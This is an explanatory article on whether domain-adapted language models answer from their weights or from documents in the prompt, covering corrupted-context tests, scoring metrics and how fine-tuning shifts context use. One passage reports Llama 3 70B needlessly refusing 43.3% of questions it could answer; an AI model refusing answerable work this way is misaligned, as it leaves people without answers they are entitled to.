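# Do fine-tuned domain models answer from memory or from the text they are given?

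## Two places an answer can come from

Developers make a domain model by training a general language model further on material from a field such as medicine, finance or law. When a prompt contains both a question and a document, the model's answer may come from the document or from what training stored in the model's weights.

In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) asked Meditron3-8B, a medical model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, whether coffee helps people lose weight. With no document in the prompt, the model answered no with a probability of 0.59, although a meta-analysis found that caffeine may reduce weight and body fat. When the researchers added a web page recommending green coffee for weight loss, the model switched to yes. When they instead added a page dismissing the idea, it answered no with a higher probability than it had without a document.

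A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights, or parameters, with no document in the prompt. Training adjusts these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text, which also makes many facts recoverable from them. For example, a model given the words "The capital of Hungary is" will probably continue with "Budapest". An answer can also come from the context, which is the text supplied in the prompt for the model to use, such as a journal article, a guideline or a web page.

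The switch to yes is some evidence that the model used the page, because it had said no without it. The evidence is weak, since 0.59 is close to a coin toss and the researchers' instructions also differed between the two prompts. The second no doesn't show which source the model used, because the weights alone produce that answer and the page would too. Most cases in ordinary use are like this second one. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that the text real search systems retrieve rarely conflicts with the model's memory. A model that answers correctly when given a correct document may therefore have ignored the document.

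Even giving a model text that contradicts the facts does not always show whether it answers from the text or from memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements followed by questions about the same facts. Some of the smaller models almost never named a book's true author after reading a false statement, but several of them could not name a single author correctly without the false statement either. Those models had no stored fact for the prompt to override, so their wrong answers are not evidence that they favour the prompt over memory. Researchers therefore also ask the same questions with no context, which is called the closed-book condition.

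### How developers adapt a model to a field

Domain adaptation means further training a general model on the texts or tasks of one field. The original model is the adapted model's general counterpart. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) compare the ways of adapting a model to ways of preparing for an exam. A student can memorise the textbook, work through practice questions with the book shut, or practise with the book open. How an adapted model uses context depends on whether its training ever presented a question and a document together.

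Continued pretraining, which is further training on raw text from a field, aims to make the model memorise the field's knowledge in its weights. The model still learns by predicting the next piece of text. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that developers trained this way on biomedical literature and clinical data, including one trained on 3.5 million patient records. The training doesn't require the model to answer questions from a document, so any effect on that skill is a side effect.

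Further training on raw domain text may make a model worse at answering from a prompt. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) continued training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on biomedical abstracts, financial news and court opinions. The average score on prompted tasks fell from 44.2 to 41.7 in biomedicine and from 58.6 to 57.6 in finance, but rose slightly in law. When the researchers fine-tuned both the original and the adapted model on the tasks themselves, the adapted one scored higher in all three fields. They concluded that raw text adds knowledge but "drastically" hurts the ability to answer from a prompt. "Drastically" seems too strong for a drop of 2.5 points, and the tasks ranged from medical exam questions to classifying financial headlines, so the scores don't specifically measure how well a model uses documents.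 To remedy the loss, the researchers followed each raw text with exercises on its content, such as summarising it, and mixed in general instructions. The resulting models beat the general one.

Training on raw text can also change how a model sounds before it changes what the model can recall. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight Qwen models on German medical text and tested them at 18 points during training. An AI judge's preference for their free-text answers reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens (word pieces). Accuracy on multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion to reach the same point. Only six models could be compared directly, and the difference just misses statistical significance (p = 0.06), so this is a tendency at best. If it holds, a fluent clinical answer is poor evidence that the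 facts behind it are in the model's weights.

Fine-tuning on questions without documents trains a model to answer from memory. It is a form of instruction tuning, in which the training data are pairs of requests and good responses. For small training sets, it seems to teach facts better than training on raw text does. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, ran some 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models and found question-answer pairs among the most effective formats and encyclopedia-style articles among the least. A model trained on Wikipedia articles about events of 2024 correctly answered only 11% of questions about those events. The models also had difficulty using newly learned facts as steps in longer reasoning, even facts they could state when asked directly.

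Each of these training examples rewards an answer that the model produced without a document, which could plausibly teach it to answer the same way when it has one. Drawing on earlier work, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes how training mostly strengthens a model's reliance on parametric knowledge when the model already gives many of the training answers. The RAFT experiments fit this account. Zhang, Patil and colleagues tuned a Llama 2 model on questions and answers, then added retrieved documents at test time. The documents raised its score on biomedical questions from 59.7 to 71.6 but lowered it on the other four datasets. On questions about the TensorFlow software library, the score fell from 86.56 to 60.29. The researchers suspect that the tuned model lacked practice in extracting information from documents. A more innocent explanation may be that it already had most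 of the answers, so the documents could only distract it. The untuned model, which started near zero, gained from documents on three of the four datasets where they hurt the tuned model.

Fine-tuning on questions with documents is the open-book version, and RAFT is an early recipe for it. A typical training example contains a question, a document that holds the answer and several distractors that do not. The target response quotes the relevant passage and reasons from it. This should teach a model to find the useful document and disregard the rest. But RAFT also leaves the useful document out of some examples to make the model memorise those answers, so even this training is partly training in recall. And if the model already knows the answer to a training question, it can get the example right without using the document. Examples with counterfactual context, where the document's answer contradicts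 what the model has learned, prevent this because the model has to use the document to get them right.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can replace domain training or be added to it. A search system finds documents for each question and puts them in the prompt, so the model's weights don't need to change. This works with any model, adapted or not. Adapted models have often gone through several kinds of training, sometimes ending with reinforcement learning (training on scored outputs). Readers can therefore infer very little from the label "medical model" about what a model has learned to do with a document.

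### Context sensitivity and knowledge robustness

Two properties describe how a model uses memory and context. Context sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when the context changes. Knowledge robustness is how well the model keeps giving right answers when the context is missing, irrelevant or false. A single scale from memory to context would conflate the two.

Some invented figures show how they come apart. Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions:

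| Imaginary model | Right answers with the correct document | With an off-topic document | With no document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, uses documents | 95 | 80 | 80 |
| Knows little, uses documents | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Knows a lot, ignores documents | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The model in the top row uses a relevant document well and falls back on its weights, with no loss of accuracy, when the document is useless. The model in the middle row uses documents equally well but has little in its weights to fall back on. The model in the bottom row is robust but not at all sensitive, so a test with only the off-topic document could not distinguish it from the model in the top row.

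The two models that use documents use them equally well, but when the correct document is removed, one loses 15 answers and the other loses 65. How much a model's answers change depends partly on how much it could already answer from memory, which will complicate every test of this kind.

False documents are harder because the two properties can conflict. A model that adopts whatever answer the document contains will be wrong whenever the document is. To resist false documents and still benefit from true ones, a model needs some way to tell them apart. This seems possible. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues counted two kinds of failure: staying wrong despite a correct document, and going from right to wrong after a false one. If models differed only in how readily they adopt a document's answer, fewer failures of one kind should mean more of the other, but Meditron3-8B had lower rates of both than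 its general counterpart.

Neither property is fixed for a given model. In experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, just rewording the question shifted the balance between memory and context by tens of percentage points.

### Why the difference matters in use

The most obvious danger of answering from memory is that the memory may be outdated. In 2025 the European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan after the drug lost its US approval for urothelial cancer. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the case to show how a model with outdated knowledge could produce a persuasive argument for a treatment that guidelines no longer support.

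Such reversals are common. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 medical questions on which Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews of medical evidence, had changed its verdict. In 2011, for instance, its reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help, though perhaps only a little and with more bacterial resistance. Without documents, eight language models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the questions, but blind guessing among the three possible verdicts would do so about a third of the time. Better evidence that the models' knowledge is outdated comes from the researchers' larger set of reviews, where average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any year before.

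Putting the new guideline in the prompt helps, but it does not guarantee a current answer. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation together with text from the updated guideline. The strongest model recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases but fully applied it in only 77.9%. Because the prompt also contained the old recommendation, any outdated advice in the answers could have come from there as easily as from the weights.

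Models need knowledge robustness when retrieval is poor. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), eighteen medical experts reviewed the passages a standard RAG system retrieved and how two models used them. Only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and adding the retrieved passages lowered the factual accuracy of the answers by up to 6%. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five general models on ten biomedical datasets and found that retrieval typically changed scores by no more than one or two points. They attribute this to the models' weak use of evidence, but scores would also change little if the documents were unhelpful or the models could already answer the questions.

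A model may also be given a document that is false. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi et al., 2026) took reports of real clinical trials and replaced the treatment with a made-up word, a mismatched medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison. Nine models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence. Without it, the same models chose "uncertain" more often, so some of the relevant knowledge was evidently in their weights. Their literal answers are somewhat defensible because the questions asked what the given studies showed, but they would still be terrible answers to give a patient.

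Neither "follow the context" nor "trust memory" can be the right rule in every case. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football World Cup. Argentina were champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match should use the new result if a prompt supplies it. But the model should not rely on false information that an attacker has slipped into its prompt, and the two can look much alike there. Augenstein considers when context should override memory an underexplored question.

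*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model should recognise the conflict, point to the passage that causes it and give both answers rather than pick one. A doctor asking about sacituzumab govitecan would then learn of both the old recommendation and its removal. Tests that accept only a yes or a no, such as *HealthContradict*, cannot credit such a reply.

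## How corrupted-context tests are built and scored

To run a corrupted-context test, researchers ask a model the same question several times and change only the document. The clean version contains the right answer. In the other versions, the document is missing, irrelevant, damaged or false. Each kind of corruption removes something different, so a model that looks robust under one kind can look fragile under another.

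In *ClashEval*, for example, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a reference page and 30 mg with one that gave the dose as 30 mg.

### Removing or replacing the document

The simplest corruption is to delete the document, which gives the closed-book condition. Lucky guesses and hints in the question can raise a model's score in this condition above what it would get from memory alone.

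A swap replaces the document with one from another question. For example, GPT-4o might get the question about olanzapine with a page on oxybutynin, a bladder drug. The prompt still contains a document of the usual kind and length, so a swap should separate the effect of the relevant content from the effect of having any document at all.

Replacing a passage with an irrelevant one can give a very different score from deleting it, although in principle both withhold the same information. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, tested six models with the proper context, with none, with a random other question's context, and with the proper context plus a random one. The prompt told the models to answer "Unanswerable" when unsure. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, Google's Flan-T5 scored 73.2% with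 the proper abstract, 56.8% with none and 13.8% with a random one. Flan-T5 had the same knowledge in all three conditions, but it never declined to answer without an abstract, while with a random one it declined more than 90% of the answerable questions and got no marks for them.

On BioASQ, another biomedical dataset, no model declined to answer when given a random abstract. The models leaned towards answering "no" instead, and GPT-4o scored 33.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Swapping the abstract therefore partly measures how a model responds to an irrelevant document. Researchers also need the closed-book score to separate the effect of missing evidence from that of changed behaviour.

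In *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) used both random passages and near misses as replacements. To find a near miss, they searched Wikipedia for the question and took the highest-ranked passage that did not contain the answer. For the olanzapine question, this might be a passage about the drug's side effects. Near misses imitate a search engine's failures better than random passages do, and they expose the model to plausible wrong answers.

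Researchers can also remove only the evidence from a document and leave the rest. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite passages this way. One question asks whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or took public transport in 2009, but the passage has figures only for 2015, so the expected answer is "unknown". This method separates the key facts from everything else a relevant document supplies, such as its topic and vocabulary.

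### Cluttering, damaging and shuffling the document

When researchers add irrelevant text, the right answer stays in the prompt and the model has to find it. Wen and colleagues appended a random passage to the correct one. This usually changed scores by less than five points and sometimes raised them.

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) compared clutter with other corruptions on a larger scale. They turned all 14,042 test questions of MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, into short reference articles. A language model then made 12 corrupted versions of each article, covering four types of corruption at three levels of severity. The researchers asked five models 700 of the questions, using a search system that fetched five articles each time. By restricting the search to clean articles or to a single type and severity of corruption, they could vary the corruption without changing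 the search system.

For the clutter condition, the language model appended two or three off-topic sentences to each article. None of the five models lost more than 4.6 points of average accuracy. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the original article was still there. It stated outright which option was correct and marked it with an asterisk, so a model could get full marks by copying.

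To imitate scanning and typing errors, Yang and colleagues changed digits in the correct answer, so that 100 might become 10 or 1000, and 123 might become 132. Accuracy fell by between 3.5 and 10.0 points. But they left the letter of the correct option in place, and presumably left answers without numbers unchanged. Digit errors are also an awkward test of tolerance for damaged text. If a scanner turns 30 mg into 3 mg, the page now contains a false dose, and a model that answers 3 mg has read it correctly. Garbled words such as "olanzap1ne" are closer to what people usually mean by bad scanning, since a careful person can still recover the meaning.

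Shuffling a passage's sentences keeps each statement but changes their order, which tests whether a model uses the links between sentences. For example, a drug label may give a dose limit in one sentence and begin the next with "In these patients". After shuffling, that phrase can refer to the wrong group. But if a single sentence contains the whole answer, shuffling leaves it intact, so an unchanged score is only weak evidence about whether the model uses those links.

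Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, shuffled smaller units, either single words or runs of three. In their main tasks, a model judges whether one statement follows from another. Shuffled text keeps its vocabulary but loses most of its grammar, so any remaining accuracy must come from the words themselves or from memory.

### Falsifying the key fact

Wu and colleagues built their false documents by changing only the answer. For numerical questions, they multiplied the true value by factors from 0.1 to 10. When the altered olanzapine page gave 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg. When the page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it answered 20 mg, its own wrong answer. Across their 1,294 questions, models adopted a false value less often the further it was from their own answer. A test that uses large errors will therefore make models look more robust than a test that uses small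 ones.

A test can also keep the true claim and add a false one. Yang and colleagues compared this design with one that silently replaces the true claim. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.7% when they replaced the correct option with a wrong one and 89.2% when they kept the correct option and added a statement that contradicted it.

The same distinction complicates their test of an unfiltered collection, in which about 79% of the retrieved articles were corrupted. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 81.6%, against 29.9% when the search returned only silently falsified articles. But 10 of the 13 versions of each article, including the clean one, still contained the correct option somewhere, so the corruption was much less severe than the 79% figure suggests.

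Some researchers replace the whole document. Ming and colleagues had a language model write several paragraphs of fabricated evidence for claims such as "wood is magnetic". For *HealthContradict*, Zhang and colleagues instead paired existing documents that disagree.

These studies differ in which answer they count as correct, so a model that repeats whatever it reads would do very well on one test and very badly on the other. Ming and colleagues told the models to use only the context, so a model asked why a branch floats on water was marked correct if it repeated the context's claim that wood is magnetic. Yang and colleagues gave no such instruction and marked the document's false answer as wrong.

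### Asking about facts no model can know

Tests can use invented facts so that a model cannot answer from memory. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote passages about made-up people, organisations and places. The small model Qwen3-4B answered 1.3% of the questions correctly without the passage and 91.4% with it in the prompt. No stored fact could help or interfere, so nearly all of the 91.4% must have come from the passage.

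They also made pairs of passages that differed in one fact, each with its own made-up name, number or date, and asked the same question about both. With the passages in the prompt, Qwen3-4B answered both versions correctly for 88.6% of the pairs. This is especially good evidence that the model read the passages, because a favourite answer or a clue in the question could be right for at most one passage in each pair.

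The researchers needed such strict tests because they were studying a method that turns a document into temporary changes to a model's weights, and they had to make sure the answers came from the document and not from what the model already knew. For the same reason, they also asked questions with an unrelated passage in the prompt. Qwen3-4B scored 18.4% with no passage and 17.1% with an unrelated one, but 6.3% of its answers used content from the unrelated passage. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of these cases, because many of the affected answers would have been wrong anyway.

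A medical version of the invented-fact test could use a made-up drug with a made-up dose. Researchers would still have to run it closed-book, because a medical model might guess something about the drug from its name. For instance, a name ending in "-pril" suggests a treatment for high blood pressure.

Invented facts test whether a model answers from the passage when it has no memory of the answer. Altering facts the model already knows tests whether it still does so when its memory disagrees with the passage. When Zhong and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, the model followed the passage 84.7% of the time and gave the original fact 11.9% of the time.

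### Drop and retention

The simplest score is the drop:

Drop = clean accuracy − accuracy with corrupted context

The drop has an obvious flaw, which is that models start from different heights. On a four-option exam, blind guessing earns 25%. A model with a clean score of 90% can lose 65 points before it reaches that level, whereas a model with a clean score of 40% can lose only 15. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore used retention, the share of above-chance performance that survives:

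R = 100 × (perturbed − chance) / (clean − chance)

Here "perturbed" is the accuracy with the corrupted input. Retention is 100 if accuracy doesn't drop and 0 if it drops to chance. A negative value means the model did worse than guessing, which happens easily when a false document points to a particular wrong option. Retention becomes unstable when the clean score is close to chance. If a model scores 30% with clean documents on a four-option exam, each percentage point of perturbed accuracy changes its retention by 20 points.

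The following figures are invented for illustration. Three models each take a 100-question exam with four options per question, once with clean documents, once with no documents, and once with documents that support a wrong option.

| Illustrative model | Clean | Closed-book | False context | Retention, closed-book | Retention, false context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 45 | 15 | 33 | −17 |
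| B | 85 | 80 | 75 | 92 | 83 |
| C | 85 | 80 | 20 | 92 | −8 |

For model A, closed-book retention is 100 × (45 − 25) / (85 − 25), or 33. The other values are calculated the same way.

Models A, B and C score about the same when given clean documents. A and C also score about the same when given false ones, although C can answer 80 questions without a document and A only 45. C knows most of the answers but loses more of them than A does when the documents are false. B and C score about the same without documents, but false documents reduce B's correct answers by five and C's by sixty.

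The results of Yang and colleagues contain a real version of this pattern:

| Model | Clean | Closed-book | Silently falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6 | 42.3 | 27.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7 | 78.6 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100.0 | 83.1 | 29.9 |

Llama resembles model A, Opus resembles B and Qwen resembles C. Llama and Qwen would seem about equally weak if we tested them only with the false documents, and we would expect Qwen to be slightly more robust than Opus if we had only the closed-book results.

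Model B's three scores don't show whether it weighs its documents sensibly or hardly reads them. Clean documents raise its score by only five points, which could be noise with 100 questions. (Opus gained 21 points from clean documents, so it certainly wasn't ignoring them.) Four-option questions about invented facts can show which is true of B, because it will score about 25% if it ignores the document it is given and should score far higher if it reads it.

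Even then, B might follow a crude rule, such as answering from memory whenever it can and using the document only when it can't. To rule that out, researchers have to give it correct documents for questions it answers wrongly from memory.

### What a small drop can mean

Sound knowledge is only one of at least six possible explanations for B's small drop. B might have ignored the context or memorised the test item during training. It might have used a shortcut, which is a surface cue that gives the answer away, such as the correct option usually being the longest. It might also have a fixed answer habit. If 70% of the correct answers in a yes-or-no test are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 70% whatever the document contains, so its retention is 100. Finally, the corruption might have left the answer in place, as the clutter in the tests by Yang and colleagues did.

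| Reason for the small drop | What researchers would find |
|---|---|
| Sound knowledge | The model gives the right answer closed-book, time after time and in different wordings |
| Ignored context | It fails invented-fact questions even with the document |
| A shortcut | It beats chance when it sees only the answer options |
| A memorised item | It does worse on newly written questions about the same facts |
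| A fixed answer habit | It picks one answer far more often than that answer is right |
| The answer left in place | Someone with no knowledge of the subject can answer from the corrupted document |

These explanations can also combine. A model might know half the answers, guess some of the others from shortcuts and ignore every document.

A damaged input can also push a model towards one answer. Its accuracy then falls even where it could still tell the options apart, which makes the drop look too large. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for this by subtracting each answer's average score before they pick the model's choice. This correction more than doubled the measured retention of one model.

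### Counting what happens in a conflict

Drop and retention say how many answers were lost but not what replaced them. For that, researchers take the questions on which the document contradicts the model's own answer and compute the context-following rate:

Context-following rate = 100 × answers that match the document / all conflict questions

The other answers either match the model's closed-book answer or match neither source. *ClashEval* shows why the "neither" answers need to be reported. On questions that each model had answered correctly without a document, GPT-4o adopted the false document's answer 60.8% of the time and Meta's Llama 3 8B, also released in 2024, did so 52.9% of the time. Llama's rate was lower only because it gave neither answer more often, in 26.3% of cases against 6.5% for GPT-4o. It kept its correct answer 20.8% of the time, against 32.7% for GPT-4o.

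Some studies report the opposite figure, the memorisation ratio, which is the share of conflict questions on which the model keeps its own answer. Subtracting it from 100 gives the context-following rate only if there are no "neither" answers. For Llama the subtraction would give 79%. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) criticises such single numbers because they don't show how strongly a model holds a given belief or how persuasive a given document is.

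Two conditional failure rates treat correct and false documents separately:

Still wrong = 100 × wrong answers with a correct document / questions the model got wrong closed-book

Turned wrong = 100 × wrong answers with a false document / questions the model got right closed-book

Wu and colleagues call the first rate prior bias and the second context bias. They point out that a test made only of false documents rewards a model for ignoring documents. Such a model would never be misled, but it would also keep its wrong answers when given a correct document. A model that copies every document would correct those answers but would also repeat the errors in false documents.

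The failure rate also depends on which answers count as failures. *ClashEval* formally defines any wrong answer as a failure, including one that matches neither the document nor the model's unaided answer. By that definition, Claude Opus, also a 2024 model, failed on 41.5% of the questions it had answered correctly unaided when it was given false documents. Counting only answers copied from the document lowers the figure to 31.3%.

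In the worked example, false documents caused C to give wrong answers to at least 60 of the 80 questions (75%) it had answered correctly closed-book. The minimum was 30 of 45 (67%) for A and 5 of 80 (6%) for B. A and C switched from right to wrong answers at about the same rate, and differed mainly in how many questions they had answered correctly closed-book.

Yang and colleagues use a measure that looks similar but starts from a different set of questions. Their mislead rate is the share of questions answered correctly with clean documents that the model gets wrong with corrupted ones. Llama 3.1 8B answered almost every question correctly with clean documents but only 42.3% without any. Most of the answers it could lose were therefore never in its memory, so its mislead rate is a poor measure of whether corrupted documents override what it has memorized.

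### Defining a conflict for each model

A document conflicts with a model's memory only if the model has a different answer stored, so labeling a page as conflicting for every model can easily be wrong. In the olanzapine example, GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg, so the correct page, which gives a limit of 30 mg, contradicted it, and a false page saying 20 mg would have agreed with it. The reverse would be true for a medical model that had learned the 30 mg limit.

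Fine-tuning changes which pages conflict with what a model knows. Suppose researchers give the same false pages about drugs to a general model and to a version of it fine-tuned on medicine. Many of the pages contradict nothing the general model knows, so it accepts them. The medical model knows more of the true answers and rejects more of the pages. Its context-following rate is lower, but the training may have taught it facts without changing how it treats documents. Training can also overwrite a correct fact, which turns an old conflict into an agreement or creates a new conflict.

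Benchmarks often build their conflicts between context and memory around a single model. For one dataset in *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) started with facts that Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, had memorised. They wrote contexts that contradicted those facts and used them to test other models too. They checked the overlap and found that every model had memorised at least 70% of the facts. For a model that had memorised only 70%, the other 30% of contexts contradict nothing in its memory. That model could answer from memory on every fact it had memorised and still follow the context 30% of the time.

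Kim and colleagues sort the questions separately for each model. They ask each question ten times without context, count it as known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if none are, and exclude the rest. Repetition matters because a model can get a single closed-book answer right by luck. Model A in the worked example got 45 questions right, but it could have done so by knowing 27 answers and guessing the other 73, about 18 of which would be right by chance.

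They then combine known and unknown questions with useful and useless contexts, which gives four situations:

| | Context contains an answer | Context is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Known question | Adopt the document's conflicting answer | Answer from memory |
| Unknown question | Use the document | Decline to answer |

The top-left cell rests on their assumption that documents are always right. They also record whether each wrong answer came from the context, the model's memory or somewhere else. They count needless refusals separately, and these were common. When allowed to decline, Llama 3 70B refused 43.3% of the questions whose answers it knew but whose context was useless. It apparently relied mostly on the document to judge whether it could answer.

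Sorting questions by what each model can answer from memory means that two models take different tests. A medical model's set may include obscure facts that it learned recently and recalls with less confidence, and Wu and colleagues found that models are more likely to adopt a document's answer when they are less confident in their own. The fairest comparison between a domain model and its general counterpart probably uses the questions that both can answer from memory, with results on each model's full set of such questions reported alongside.

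### ConSens

All these measures require judging whether an answer matches the document, which is hard with free text. *CONSENS* (Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much more likely an answer becomes when the document is in the prompt.

They first compute the answer's perplexity, which measures how unexpected its words are. In their version, each word's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, so a word with a probability of 1 in 4,000 has a perplexity of 4,000. They skip small words such as "and" and any word that already appears in the question, then average the rest. With P₀ as the average without the document and P₁ as the average with it, the score is:

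ConSens = 2 / (1 + e^(−r)) − 1, where r = log(P₀ / P₁)

With natural logarithms this simplifies to (P₀ − P₁) / (P₀ + P₁). The score approaches 1 when the document makes the answer much more likely, is 0 when it makes no difference, and approaches −1 when it makes the answer much less likely.

One example is the question "What is David Baker known for?", with the answer that he is a biochemist and computational biologist. The score uses only the words "biochemist", "computational" and "biologist". Their average perplexity is about 3,978 without a document and about 186 after a sentence on Baker's work designing proteins, which gives a score of 0.91. That sentence contains none of the three words, so the score doesn't depend on copying. A sentence about a footballer of the same name gives a score below −0.9.

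The researchers also tried ConSens on 657 questions about biomedical abstracts, with answers that GPT-4o had written from the full text. The average score was 0.95 with the full abstract and 0.27 after they removed the two sentences the question was based on. ConSens scored a random case with the full abstract higher than a random case with the sentences removed 93% of the time. A much slower method, in which a large language model checked each answer against the context, did so 75% of the time.

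But the probabilities came from Llama 3.2 1B, a far smaller model than GPT-4o, which wrote the answers. ConSens could therefore show that the abstract supported an answer, but not that GPT-4o had used the abstract. If a medical model gives the 30 mg limit for olanzapine from memory, the score will still be high if the text contains the dose and the small model assigns it a low probability without the text.

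Researchers with access to the medical model's own probabilities could use those instead, but existing knowledge would again be a problem. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so if the model already assigns the answer a very high probability, the document might lower the perplexity only from 1.1 to 1.0, for a score of about 0.05. With a score that low, the model would appear to have ignored the document even if it had read every word.

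## What happens to context use during ordinary fine-tuning

Researchers can track how a model's treatment of documents changes during fine-tuning by saving copies of the model along the way and running the same conflict test on each one. A test on the finished model shows only the end result. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested their models every 50 training steps. The models first became more likely to follow text that contradicted their memory, and then less likely.

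### A rise and then a fall

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned three general models of about 7 billion parameters: Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B. They trained them on TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca, three popular instruction-tuning datasets that cover general assistant tasks rather than any one field.

The main tests contradicted things the models had probably learned in pretraining. One set used biographies of 500 real people in which a program had swapped names and achievements, so that, for example, Enrico Fermi painted the Mona Lisa. Another had 400 questions about invented world events. In one passage, an earthquake in 2030 destroys much of Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. A model that follows the passage should name Herat when asked for the capital. The third set used no documents and asked for altered quotations, such as a version of "Absence makes the heart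 grow" that ends in "heavy" instead of "fonder". The score was the share of outputs that contained the answer given in the prompt, which is close to the context-following rate.

When the researchers trained Llama2-7B on TULU, this score rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. On the world events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% and then gradually declined. The same rise and fall appeared across the model families and training sets.

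The average score on four standard benchmarks kept rising long after context use had peaked. One of the four was SQuAD, a reading test in which the passage contains the answer, but because its passages are true, a model can also answer correctly from memory. A developer who keeps the copy of the model with the best benchmark scores will therefore probably keep one from well after context use peaked.

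Testing only the original and finished models would have shown a slight improvement, from 30% to 35%, and missed nearly all of the rise and fall. The rise is harder to interpret than the fall because a model with no instruction tuning often fails to answer in the expected form, so some of the early gain may come from learning to answer questions at all.

Goyal and colleagues ruled out several ordinary explanations for the fall in context use. It persisted when the prompt told the model to answer only from the context. It also appeared whether they updated all of the model's weights or used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Context use often peaked well before the model had seen all the training data once, so the fall was not caused by training on the same examples too many times.

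### Which training examples cause the fall

Facts learned during fine-tuning may be one reason models answer from memory. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, found evidence for this in an earlier generation of models. They studied Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering system that builds on Google's T5 model and reads up to 100 retrieved passages. When they replaced the answer in every passage with a different one, the system rarely gave the original answer. When it did, that answer had usually appeared in the fine-tuning data. On one dataset, the memorisation ratio was 4.1% for answers that appeared in the fine-tuning data and 0.45% for those that did not. On another, the figures were 9.4% and 2.8%.

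Chen and colleagues concluded that the memorised answers came almost exclusively from fine-tuning. Their comparison is some evidence for this, but answers that appear in both training and test data are often famous names, which the model would also have learned best during pretraining. Chen and colleagues also warned that models with much richer knowledge might rely on memory more often.

Fine-tuning changed how Llama 2 treated facts that the training data did not mention, so new facts in the data do not explain why its use of context declined. About 5% of the Alpaca examples mention countries or their capitals. Goyal and colleagues removed these examples, trained Llama2-7B on the rest and tested it on passages with false capitals, such as one that made Lyon the capital of France. The model's use of context still rose and then fell.

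A shortage of documents in the training data does not seem to fully explain the fall in context use. Only about 30% of Alpaca examples include any context, and the model must answer the rest unaided, but context use still fell when models were trained on that 30% alone. It also fell when they were trained on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

Removing the examples whose context the model hardly needed did prevent the drop in context use. The researchers identified these examples by measuring the perplexity of each target response without its context, since low perplexity means the model could have produced much of the response anyway. When they removed the quarter of Alpaca examples with the lowest perplexity, fine-tuning barely reduced context use, and with the same filter on SQuAD, context use did not fall at all. The smaller amount of data cannot be the reason,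 because keeping only the examples with context had removed far more data without helping. However, training on the filtered Alpaca data gave lower scores on standard benchmarks than training on all of Alpaca.

A context can be redundant in two ways. The model may already know the answer, as when the question is which country Lionel Messi plays for and the context is an overview of his career. Less obviously, the target response can itself reveal what the context says. Suppose the request is to list a country's five highest scorers, and the context only names the country. During training, the model predicts each word of the target response from the correct earlier words. Once it has the first player's name, it can infer the country and recall the other four without using the context. A training set may therefore contain many examples that seem to teach the model to use the context but mostly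 reward recall.

### The gradient explanation

Each training example pushes the model's weights in the direction that would reduce the error on that example. This push, called the gradient, is usually stronger when the error is larger. Goyal and colleagues use this to explain why redundant examples reduce context use late in fine-tuning.

At first, the model makes large errors on examples that need the context. These examples dominate the training updates, so the model learns to use the context more. As its errors on them shrink, they contribute less to the updates, and examples where the context is redundant make up a larger share. The model can reduce its remaining error on those by relying on memory, so training begins to move it back towards memory.

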